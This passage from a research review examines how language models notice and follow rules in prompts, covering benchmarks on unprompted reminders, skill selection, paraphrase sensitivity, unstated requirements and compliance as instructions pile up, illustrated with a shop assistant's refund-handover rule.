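The researchers kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 could handle it when the early remark and the later message appeared side by side, but could not guess the right reminder from the later message alone. Every task therefore requires connecting the remark to the message, which at least one capable model can do when the two appear together.

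The models tested were Qwen3-32B, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, the last at three levels of reasoning. In conversations of about 2,500 tokens, Qwen3-32B did worst, giving the reminder in 50% of the plain cases. The system prompt told every model to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, so "unprompted" means only that nobody asked for the reminder at the moment it was needed.

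For 440 of the scenarios, the researchers extended the conversations to as many as 100,000 tokens with unrelated dialogue, and ran each one with and without a final question asking directly about the early remark. GPT-4o answered the question almost perfectly at every length, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained little besides the remark and the later message, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44%.

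Forgetting can't explain the fall, but a direct question helps the model in two ways. "Where did you put the laptop charger?" prompts the model to look back, and it also repeats words from the remark the model has to find. The comparison can't show which matters more.

The figures for casual remarks probably understate how well models follow rules. When the user's early remark also asked for a heads-up, GPT-4.1's success on State-Tracking rose from 57% to 100% in short conversations, and from 31% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. A rule in a system prompt is already an explicit request. Models can still miss explicit requests, though, as Mittal (2026) found for formatting instructions that models forget while working on a task.

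### Triggers that share almost no words with the rule

Zhang and colleagues also counted the words each early remark shared with the later message, ignoring very common words and those of fewer than four letters. They measured similarity in meaning with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists align, where 1 is an exact alignment. The table shows both measures alongside GPT-4.1's results. The two coding rates are calculated from the researchers' published totals.

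| Type of task | Pairs with no word in common | Similarity in meaning | Reminders, short conversations | Reminders, 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Adherence | 5% | 0.63 | 96% | 90% |
| Safe Coding | 58% | 0.55 | 63% | 38% |
| Attention Recovery | 96% | 0.49 | 96% | 73% |
| State-Tracking | 94% | 0.48 | 57% | 31% |
| Temporal Grounding | 98% | 0.46 | 59% | 26% |

Four of the five rows fit the idea that shared words help. Logical Adherence, where almost every pair shares a word, scores far higher than the two types in which almost none do. GPT-4o's score on it stayed near 90% even at 100,000 tokens, while its scores on the types with little overlap collapsed. The researchers conclude that the shared words act as a cue that leads the model back to the rule.

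However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared words, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The pairs in Logical Adherence are closer in meaning. Their early remarks are rules rather than passing facts, and the later message often proposes what the rule forbids. For example, an 85-dollar order is more clearly related to a 50-dollar limit than arriving at home is to a cello.

Attention Recovery is the exception, with almost no shared words and a success rate of 96% in short conversations. The user in these tasks has usually said that they will come back to the interrupted work, so the end of the interruption is a natural cue. Shared words are evidently not necessary when something else makes the connection obvious. The smaller drop at 40,000 tokens is harder to interpret because the long versions of these tasks have only about 17 turns of conversation, compared with more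 than 1,200 for the other everyday tasks. They have fewer turns because their filler consists of long maths and coding solutions.

Stronger models also seem to need shared wording less as a cue. At high effort, GPT-5.2 had a 98% success rate across all five types, and in most of the scenarios the rule and the later message have no word in common. Its success rate was still 93% at 40,000 tokens. This benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of wording, which would require keeping the rule and the situation fixed and changing only the wording of the later message.

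Shared words and similar meaning matter more when software has to search for the rule before passing it to the model. Some applications store earlier text in a database and fetch only the passages that most resemble the latest message. In the same study, such a search fetched the relevant remark in 57% of the Temporal Grounding tasks, against 96% of the Logical Adherence tasks (counting only the first remark where there were two). When the user's message also contained an unrelated request, the figures fell to 15% and 70%. One user had mentioned an anniversary toast at 4:45 pm, and later asked the time while sorting camera files. The search returned six passages about photography but not the one about the toast. The model can't apply a rule it never received, so a developer whose rules are stored in such a database should check what the search returned before rewriting anything.

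### A model that is busy with something else

Customers usually send a complaint along with something else, such as "You billed me twice. Can you explain the second charge?" Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of an extra request by adding an unrelated one to the later message and leaving the rest unchanged. Across all types of task, GPT-4.1's reminder rate fell from 73% to 37% and GPT-4o's from 63% to 22%, while that of GPT-5.2 at high effort fell only from 98% to 92%.

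The words that should have set off the reminder were identical in both versions, so the extra request must have caused the fall. The fall is therefore stronger evidence of competition from the main task than of how widely a model understands a rule. If a shop's assistant misses a double charge, its developer can check for this competition by also trying the complaint without the question.

A demanding task can interfere even after it is over. In another of their experiments, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B worked on a problem from a hard mathematics competition between the early remark and the later message, with its full reasoning left in the conversation. The model gave the reminder in about 76% of cases after the shortest attempts, of around 3,000 tokens, but only about 40% after the longest, of around 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder more often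 when it had solved the problem (47%) than when it had not (38%).

The researchers suggest that a model struggling with a problem has less capacity left for anything else. They may be right, but the failed attempts also came from generally harder problems, and a confused solution between a rule and its trigger may itself make the rule easier to miss. Either way, we can learn little from these misses about the wording of the rule.

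### Messages that look alike but differ in meaning

Once a message makes a rule relevant, the model has to judge whether the rule's condition is met. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Maze*, tested this on 397 tasks from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Each prompt contains a standard operating procedure, a branching set of rules averaging about 5,000 tokens, and some input such as a customer conversation. The model has to give the answer that the procedure prescribes. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, got 132 tasks entirely right. This score doesn't show how well models perform in everyday use, because the models are from 2025 and the researchers chose inputs that staff had found troublesome.

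The researchers note that models had trouble telling apart situations that are similar in form but different in meaning. They don't count these errors separately, but they give an example. A customer threatens to file a complaint unless something happens, then ends by saying "I'll let it slide this time." The models still treated the conversation as a complaint. The shop's assistant would make the same error if it handed over a customer who wrote "I was going to ask for a refund, but the replacement has arrived", where the word "refund" makes the rule easy to find but also easy to misapply.

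In another example, the customer is driving, and the transcript includes the car's spoken warnings. The customer's only relevant word, "yes", appears in the middle of a speeding alert, and the models missed it. The researchers found that 166 of DeepSeek's wrong answers involved difficulty with real conversation and 177 departed from the procedure, with some answers doing both.

Some of the departures occurred because models misjudged whether a trigger had been met. In their written reasoning, several models treated a condition as met when it wasn't and moved on to a later step. Models also tended to follow a general rule where the procedure gave priority to a more specific one.

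Forgetting is unlikely to explain any of this, because the procedure and the conversation arrive in the same prompt. Following the procedure was also the task, so the models did not have to work out for themselves that it mattered. The size of the procedures is a more serious alternative explanation. The broad ones have 58 possible end points on average, and a model that can judge a single trigger correctly might still reach the wrong one. A shop with one rule about refunds would avoid that difficulty, but its model would still have to handle customers who change their minds.

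### Conditions stated without "if"

A prompt can also imply a condition without stating it outright. A developer might write that the billing team looks after anyone unhappy about a payment, and leave the model to infer that it should pass those customers to that team.

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, wrote 100 short essays that convey conditions indirectly, without using "if", "unless" or "whenever". One essay describes Gideon, who paints tiny sailboats inside teacups. It mentions in separate sentences that keepsakes from his childhood make him nostalgic and that he tends to paint the teacups when he feels that way. The test question is whether Gideon, whose old toy soldier has just turned up, would paint a teacup now. In an easier version of the test, a single sentence states the whole condition.

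The test was meant for memory systems, which summarise conversations, store the summaries and fetch them later. Most failures on the indirect essays came from summaries that had lost or blurred the condition. In one example, a character starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation reaches eight out of ten, and the stored notes include the figures and his bursts of focus but not the threshold. Errors in which the model had the right memory and still drew the wrong conclusion were rare. People checked 364 classifications across the whole benchmark and found no such errors, though the researchers give a few examples from elsewhere. In one of these, the model had the memory that a character makes leaf bookmarks in autumn and still answered "maybe" when asked about March.

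Lost memory therefore explains most of these failures, so they are little evidence about recognition. The indirect essays also differ from the easier ones in two ways, by omitting the "if" and by spreading the condition over three sentences. If anything, the rarity of reasoning errors suggests that models can apply a condition without an "if" when they are given the text and asked about it.

### Choosing a skill from its description

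Researchers can observe recognition directly in coding agents. Many of these agents use *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. To save space, the agent at first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. Logs record whether the agent opened the file, and so whether it recognised that the skill applied.

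Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, gave eight models 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. They ran every model in two harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions). In the Claude Code harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill in 32% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 97%, the lowest and highest shares for any model in either harness. Once they had opened a skill, the two models followed its steps about equally well, scoring 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1, so DeepSeek's main weakness in that harness was recognising that a skill applied.

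How often a model recognises that a rule applies also depends on the harness and the tasks. In the other harness, Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 65% of the tasks. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which gave agents 83 skills for checking financial software, reported a rate close to zero for the same model in every harness tested. Claude Opus 4.7 opened the relevant skill in 97% of Han and colleagues' tasks in Claude Code, but *SkillsBench* (2026) recorded 68% for the same model and harness on other tasks. A published figure is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will recognise the triggers in your own prompt.

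Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, come closest to separating recognition from the distraction of a main task. They took 82 tasks, each supplied with the skills it needed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. Three open models either worked on the task and opened whichever skills they chose, or only had to pick the relevant skills from the list.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened while working | Needed skills picked when only choosing |
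|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 74% |

The right-hand column shows that recognition itself becomes harder in a long list. But the models could still identify most of the skills they failed to open while working. When working with the long list, they opened no skills in more than half of the runs.

On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with blank placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the models opened rose from 19% to 64%, so the length of the prompt wasn't the main reason they had missed skills. Meaningful descriptions of irrelevant skills apparently draw attention away from the right one, as you would expect if attention has a fixed total weight. A system prompt with dozens of rules may have the same problem even if it is short enough for the model to read easily.

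An agent may see that a skill is relevant and decide to manage without it, so an unopened skill is not always a failure of recognition. The models' success rate on the tasks fell less steeply, from 52% to 39%, so they could sometimes do without the help. The shop's assistant does not have that choice, because its rule requires a transfer even when it could answer the customer well.

Making the model consider every option seems to help. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) tested a method in which the model lists all its available tools in each response, including those it won't use. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, against 68.4% with the usual structured format. The method also dropped that format, so the listing may not explain the whole improvement. Rewording the system prompts and tool definitions changed the two figures to 85.3% and 69.9%, so it made less difference than changing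 how the model had to respond.

Other edits to a description can matter much more. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often, although the tool itself had not changed. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends including the concrete terms that a relevant task would contain, and gives "Handles releases" as an example of a description with nothing for the model to match. *SkillAxe* (2026) revises such descriptions automatically. All this fits the idea that shared words help, but a description can contain only the words its author expects users to choose.

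### When the user words the request differently

Users choose their own words, so a developer needs to know what happens when the request changes but the skill's description stays the same. The skill studies with the clearest figures didn't test this. They varied the models, the harnesses or the number of skills, but kept the requests the same.

Researchers have begun to build the necessary tests. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) paraphrases users' requests in one test and, in another, removes the phrases in a tool's description that directly match the request. Testing these changes separately shows whether a failure concerns the user's wording or the developer's. *SkillReason* (2026) has 3,729 short requests that say what the user wants to achieve but don't name the skill needed, which the system must find among 61,228 skills. These requests are closer to "You billed me twice" than to "I want my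 money back", because the system has to infer what would help before it can find a match.

In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a more controlled experiment with coding agents. One task contains a complaint that a server can't read a request's headers (the lines of information sent with it), followed by an instruction to fix this. The matching skill is described as handling request headers. They will keep the skill's description fixed and change the task in one of five ways: remove the instruction and leave only the complaint, name a technique, add urgency, ask the agent to gather information first, or add an unrelated job. For each set-up, they will use a description that leads the agent to open the skill about half the time, so that the rate can rise or fall.

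The version that leaves only the complaint is much like a message from a customer who reports a double charge without asking for anything. However, with ten runs of each version per task and set-up, only a large effect will be visible. The complaint also still contains "request" and "headers", which both appear in the skill's description. The experiment can therefore show whether agents need an explicit request, but not whether they would find the skill if the user described the same problem in entirely different words.

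## What rewording does to compliance

"Rewording" can apply to the rule, which the shop's developer controls, or to customers' messages, which the developer doesn't. The developer might replace "pass the conversation to a human" with "transfer the customer to a member of staff" in the rule. Only rewording a message produces a paraphrased case, as when a customer writes "I want my money back" instead of "I want a refund" and the rule stays the same.

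If the wording of a rule happens to lower compliance, it affects every conversation until the developer replaces it, whereas a request with such wording affects one customer. Many experiments reword the rule and the request at the same time, because they put both in a single message.

Early studies such as *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) and *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that equivalent prompts could produce quite different scores. Models have improved since then, and researchers now dispute how much of the effect was real.

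### Ten versions of one request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt sets a task with at least one requirement that a short program can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. The 25 types of requirement include writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and producing valid JSON (a structured data format). The requirement is part of the user's message, so this study rewords the rule and the request together.

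A language model wrote nine variants of every prompt, three by each of three methods. The first method only rephrased the prompt, so the blog post became a "blog-style article" that still had to be at least 400 words long. The second added a harmless extra requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the scoring ignored. The third changed the requirement itself, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. If a requirement had nothing to adjust, as with JSON, the model wrote a different task with the same requirement. The enlarged benchmark, IFEval++, has ten prompts per case, including the original.

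Automatic rewriting can produce a prompt that is impossible to satisfy or that no longer matches the scoring program. To catch these errors, GPT-5-mini checked each variant against the program's code. When the researchers planted errors in 900 test variants, GPT-5-mini caught 898, and in a second round it caught 2,997 of 3,000. The researchers also repaired faults in the original benchmark. For example, one prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program accepted only answers with fewer than six.

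Their measure gives a case no credit unless the model passes every version of it:

reliable@k = 1 if all k responses pass, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all 541 cases. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. The table gives the scores of four of the 46 models as percentages. Each middle column combines the original prompt with three variants of one type, so k = 4 there.

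| Model | Original only | Plus 3 rephrasings | Plus 3 with an extra requirement | Plus 3 with a changed requirement or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's score falls from 95.9 to 78.4, a relative drop of 18.3% and the smallest of any model. Qwen3-0.6B has the largest drop, at 61.8%. These are the study's headline figures, but six of the nine variants do more than reword the prompt. With rephrasings alone, GPT-5 drops by 5.7% and Qwen3-0.6B by 28.6%. These drops are smaller partly because they are based on four prompts instead of ten, but the other two middle columns also use four, and all four models in the table score lower there than with rephrasings alone.

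Dong and colleagues conclude that most models handle rephrasing well. They suggest that a model only has to understand a rephrased prompt again, while the other variants also make the answer harder to plan and write. The results for different requirements support this. Across six of the stronger models, the requirement to include a title had a pass rate of 99.1% on single prompts and 96.0% on complete sets of ten, compared with 79.7% and 38.7% for the requirement to write entirely in capitals. A model that fails the capitals requirement because of one lower-case letter has presumably still understood the instruction.

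The researchers saw the same fragility when they changed only a number. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many of Qwen3-8B's passes into failures. This is a weakness in carrying out an instruction, and it would hardly affect the shop's assistant, because transferring a customer is a single action.

### What an all-or-nothing score measures

A score that requires ten passes in a row falls steeply even if rewording does no harm at all. If a model passes each prompt with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes all k prompts is p^k. For GPT-5's accuracy on the original prompts this gives:

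0.959^4 ≈ 0.85 and 0.959^10 ≈ 0.66

So a model that found every variant as easy as the original could still lose almost a third of its score if its errors were independent. GPT-5 did better, scoring 0.90 on the original and three rephrasings and 0.78 on all ten, because when it fails one version of a case, it is likely to fail others too. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22 on all ten, but would have scored below 0.01 if its errors were independent.

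GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, so it must have passed at least 90.4% of the individual rephrasings. Its average loss from rephrasing is therefore at most 5.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B's average loss is at most 16.6 points.

Dong and colleagues also sent four models the same prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in the output switched on. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of cases on a single attempt, 85.6% when it had to pass all ten attempts at the same prompt, and 71.0% when it had to pass ten different prompts. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 87.6%, 71.0% and 58.8%, so more than half of its drop appeared even when the prompt stayed the same. This comparison is rough because the main test used each model's most probable output and so had little randomness.

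Most of the shop's customers send their complaint once, so the average pass rate determines how many complaints the assistant hands over. The all-or-nothing score matters more for a rule that someone wants to get around, such as a ban on revealing other customers' addresses, because a user who can try ten wordings needs only one to work.

The two figures can rank models differently. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten. A developer who picks a model by its ordinary benchmark score may therefore miss a more consistent one.

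A system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions better brought no improvement, and some prompts that gave it a persona lowered the score on all ten by up to 8.2%. Asking a model in advance how confident it was of following a prompt predicted compliance barely better than guessing. More reasoning usually helped, particularly with GPT-5-mini, though Qwen3-32B got worse.

Newer models have generally been less affected by rewording. The score on all ten prompts rose from 57.1% for Llama-3.1-70B to 71.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so a leading model today would probably lose less than the 5.5 points GPT-5 lost.

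### Average compliance under paraphrase

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured average compliance directly in a smaller test. Their paper, *RAIN-Merging*, introduces a way to combine the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model trained to follow instructions. They wanted to know whether the combined model had learned to follow instructions in general or only in familiar phrasings. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each of 200 IFEval prompts, then compared accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the 600 paraphrases. As in IFEval++, the rule and the request changed together.

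| Model | Role | Original prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained to follow instructions | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning model | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| The two combined | Both | 61.3% | 61.8% |

Rewording changed the scores of two of the three models by only a point or two, which could easily be chance with only 200 originals. The reasoning model lost seven points, which is less likely to be chance, and it was also the weakest of the three at following the original instructions. In the larger study, Qwen3-0.6B was likewise weak at following the original instructions and lost more when they were reworded.

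These averages are compatible with the large drops on IFEval++. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears in both studies, lost under two points on average here. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it fell from 73.0% on the original prompts to 34.8% when it had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Most of that gap comes from requiring ten passes and from the variants that changed more than the wording.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

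Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research came from how researchers marked the answers. They reworded only the instructions around each question, so their study tests the effect of rewording a rule. GPT-4o wrote 12 versions of the instructions, which differed in wording, in how they asked for the answer and in whether the options had letters or numbers. Seven models answered the same questions from six benchmarks under each version.

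Multiple-choice benchmarks often score a model by the probabilities it assigns to the listed options rather than by what it writes. Scored this way, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Hua and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one, and the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The low scores apparently arose because Gemma gave correct answers in forms that the first method marked wrong.

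Careful scoring by program also worked. On mathematics problems, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the ranking of the models was about as stable as with the model judge.

A developer can make the same mistake when testing the shop's assistant. A script that searches replies for "I'll transfer you" will miss "a colleague will take over from here", so the rule will seem to fail under some wordings. The developer can avoid this by checking whether the transfer took place.

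A model used as a judge also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt might affect its judgments. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this objection and tests the stability of 25 judges from six providers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times each, under two equivalent sets of instructions. For several questions, the answer that won most often changed with the instructions, though ten questions are too few to estimate how common this is. Hua and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on trusting the judge, however, because people who marked a sample of the answers largely agreed with its marks.

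Those human marks also show that some sensitivity remains. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one answer per question for each of the 12 versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, changing the instructions changed whether the answer was correct. For the other 73%, the 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect, a share that ranged from 52% on very hard science questions to 88% on short factual ones.

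The 27% figure sounds worse than it is because requiring all 12 answers to agree is another all-or-nothing measure. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of differing from the model's usual result on that question, about 31% of questions would have at least one that differed (1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 0.31), so small, scattered slips would be enough to produce the figure.

The argument about scoring applies less to IFEval++. Its program measures a property that the prompt explicitly asks for, such as the answer's length, however the model phrases the rest. The score drops there mostly reflect real failures, even if few of them come from misunderstanding the wording.

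### Rewording only the request

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) did the reverse of Hua and colleagues, keeping the instructions the same and rewording the questions, much as different customers word the same complaint differently. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and 34 models from 2024 or earlier answered all the versions.

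On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the paraphrases affected strong and weak models in similar ways. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

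Some of the lost accuracy may have come from memorisation rather than understanding. These benchmarks have been public for years, so models may have seen the original questions in training. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they found slightly larger effects on older benchmarks, though with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. The shop's assistant has no memorised answers to its customers' complaints, so rewording them would not reduce its accuracy in this way.

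The changed answers are better evidence that the wording of a request matters, since they don't depend on the original being the easier version. But many of the questions were hard for these models, and a model that is nearly evenly split between two options can change its answer for almost any reason. "I want my money back" is much easier to classify than those questions.

### Evidence from inside the model

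If rewording an instruction has little effect on a model's behaviour, we would expect it to have little effect on the model's internal state too. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) examined this in two small open models. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and later layers build on the output of earlier ones.

Researchers gave Llama3-8B 1,920 short stories, first with the question "What topic is this text about?" and then with "What emotion does this text express?". They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt and fitted a mathematical map from the states under the topic question to those under the emotion question. The map summarises how changing the question changes the model's internal state.

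Next, they fitted new maps using three paraphrases of the emotion question, and tested how well these predicted the states under its original wording for stories left out of the fitting. Their measure was:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared distance between the topic and emotion states)

A value of 1 means the map accounts for the whole change. In all but the earliest layers of Llama3-8B, the maps from the paraphrases did nearly as well as one fitted to the original wording, so the model had evidently converted the different wordings into much the same internal instruction early on. In LLaVA-OneVision, which was asked about the artistic style of images, this happened mainly in the deeper layers.

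The result fits the finding that paraphrasing does little harm on average, and suggests a reason for it. But it covers only one direct question per model, placed right beside the material it concerns. The paraphrase test also didn't check whether the models' answers stayed the same, and a small internal difference could still change a borderline decision.

### Wording and unnamed cases compared

Rewording an instruction changes a capable model's average compliance by a few percentage points. Weak models can lose more, and any model scores lower if it has to succeed on many wordings in a row.

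But these experiments don't test the hardest part of following the shop's rule, which is noticing when it applies. An instruction to write 400 words or name an emotion applies from the moment the model reads it. The shop's assistant has to notice that a rule from far back in its prompt applies to the current message. The wording of the message could matter more in that case, since words it shares with the rule can help a model find the rule. The paraphrases were also mild. In Dong and colleagues' example, the phrase "at least 400 words" is unchanged after the rephrasing.

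The losses on unnamed cases can be far larger. In the yes-or-no test by Nunes and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus missed most of the cases that broke a rule's purpose but not its wording. Newer models may do better, but a model that treats the shop's three nouns as a complete list will miss every double charge, even if it understands English well.

Whether rewording or unnamed cases cause more misses depends on how many customers raise each kind. Suppose that 30 of the shop's 100 relevant customers paraphrase a named case and 10 raise an unnamed one. If the assistant misses 5% of the first group and half of the second, that is one or two misses from rewording and five from unnamed cases. If 80 paraphrase and two raise an unnamed case, the same rates give four misses from rewording and one from an unnamed case.

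Rewording a rule also affects the two kinds of miss differently. A new wording may lead the model to start following the rule in some paraphrased cases and stop following it in others. But it will do little for the customer who was billed twice if the rule still lists only refunds, chargebacks and cancellations without stating what they have in common.

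## Why adding more named cases is not enough

After a model misses a double charge, the developer can add double charges to the rule, and a model that reads literally will then hand over customers who report one. The next day, one customer writes that a discount code didn't work at the checkout, and another that a free trial turned into a paid subscription. Both want their money back, but neither problem is in the rule. The developer can add these cases too, and keep adding one after every miss.

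Adding named cases works well when a rule has only a few possible cases, and it leaves little to interpretation. Most rules have more, and the developer learns about them mainly from customers the assistant has already failed.

### Cases the author did not think of

Yang and colleagues studied unstated requirements in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered requirements that a developer might plausibly have, drawing on prompts that developers had published, a model's list of things that could go wrong, and mistakes in trial outputs. They kept 20 per task, each of which at least one of three annotators considered important.

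Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Short programs or a model judge then checked the answers against all 20. People agreed with 95.6% of a sample of the judge's verdicts.

Leaving out a requirement lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Models reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases overall, but in 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. Training has probably taught models to meet format requirements such as opening with a summary, because many applications want one. A conditional requirement, such as warning about the weather, matters only for some trips, so a model is less likely to meet it without being told to.

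Developers also seem poor at judging what they need to write down. Without any instruction, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts. Much of the text in those prompts therefore covered things models did anyway. This may not be entirely the developers' fault, since companies presumably train models to do what developers most often request.

Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as accuracy on stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, and a developer who had relied on that behavior would have found nothing in the prompt to explain the change.

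A requirement missing from a prompt resembles an unnamed case, because in both the model has to supply something the author wants but didn't write down. But with an unnamed case, the prompt contains a related rule. The shop's prompt tells the assistant to hand some customers over and gives three examples, which are evidence of what the developer would want for a double charge. A travel prompt that never mentions visas gives no such evidence. The three examples can also count against handing over a customer with a double charge, if the model treats them as a complete list, whereas leaving out visas doesn't imply that they are excluded.

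The 22.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of coverage on unnamed cases. It also includes only near-perfect performance, so a model that gave a weather warning on 90% of the trips that needed one would not count. The results suggest that models are least likely to supply a behaviour the prompt leaves out when that behaviour depends on a condition, and that an updated model can stop supplying one that the old model did.

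A developer can estimate how much a list still misses by sorting a sample of relevant messages into types. If the sample has n messages, and n₁ of the types occur exactly once, then:

P(next relevant message is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / n

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the share of future cases that will be of types missing from a sample, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of types that occur once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If 200 messages about undoing a payment include 12 types that occur once each, about 6% of future messages will be of new types, which a rule that names every type in the sample still won't name. The estimate assumes that the mix of messages stays the same, but a new product or payment method would change it.

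### What happens as instructions pile up

Even a developer who knew every case would have to fit them all into a prompt that already contains other instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) built a benchmark from real agent prompts, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each.

Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as those that called for different formats. Compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

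In Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, the same Llama model followed 88% of instructions when it had two and 66% when it had ten. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 56% to 39%. The researchers had excluded outright contradictions, but suspected "soft conflicts", meaning pairs that are hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating one. They had a model attempt every pair of instructions separately and counted how often it missed at least one of the two. The conflict score of a prompt with k instructions was:

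score = (sum of these counts over all ordered pairs) / k

The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. With k instructions, there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the score equals k − 1 times the average for a single pair. That average barely changed, from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 / 9 ≈ 0.23 with ten. The pairs were no harder to satisfy, but each instruction could conflict with more others.

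Stronger models show the same decline, but only at higher counts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden letter, and checked the answers with a program. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every constraint in 64.2% of prompts. The success rate fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Many of the constraints were hard even alone (the average success rate was 71%), so these thresholds don't carry over to ordinary prompts.

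Across all models, the average pass rate for an individual constraint followed a simple curve:

pass rate with k constraints ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each extra constraint lowered the success rate of every other one by about 8% of its current value. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of them but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Vasileva found that failures within a model were almost independent, except among constraints that depended on the same feature of the text, such as its number of sentences. If so, choosing constraints carefully doesn't avoid the problem, and only better compliance with each one helps.

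*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models with up to 20 instructions at once. Given one instruction, each model followed it about 96% of the time. Given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. But the researchers drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22 and kept combinations that were impossible to satisfy. For example, a requirement to produce JSON conflicts with nine of the other instructions. A set of 20 that includes it will also include about eight of those nine on average, so a model that produces JSON can follow at most about 12 of the 20. Part of the drop is therefore due to impossible prompts. Even so, of the 216 pairs of instructions that a model could satisfy, about 12% failed more often than expected from the individual rates.

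Adding cases after every miss can create such clashes in a real prompt. If the shop's developer adds "unwanted subscription" to the refund rule, the rule may then contradict an older instruction telling the assistant to handle subscription questions itself.

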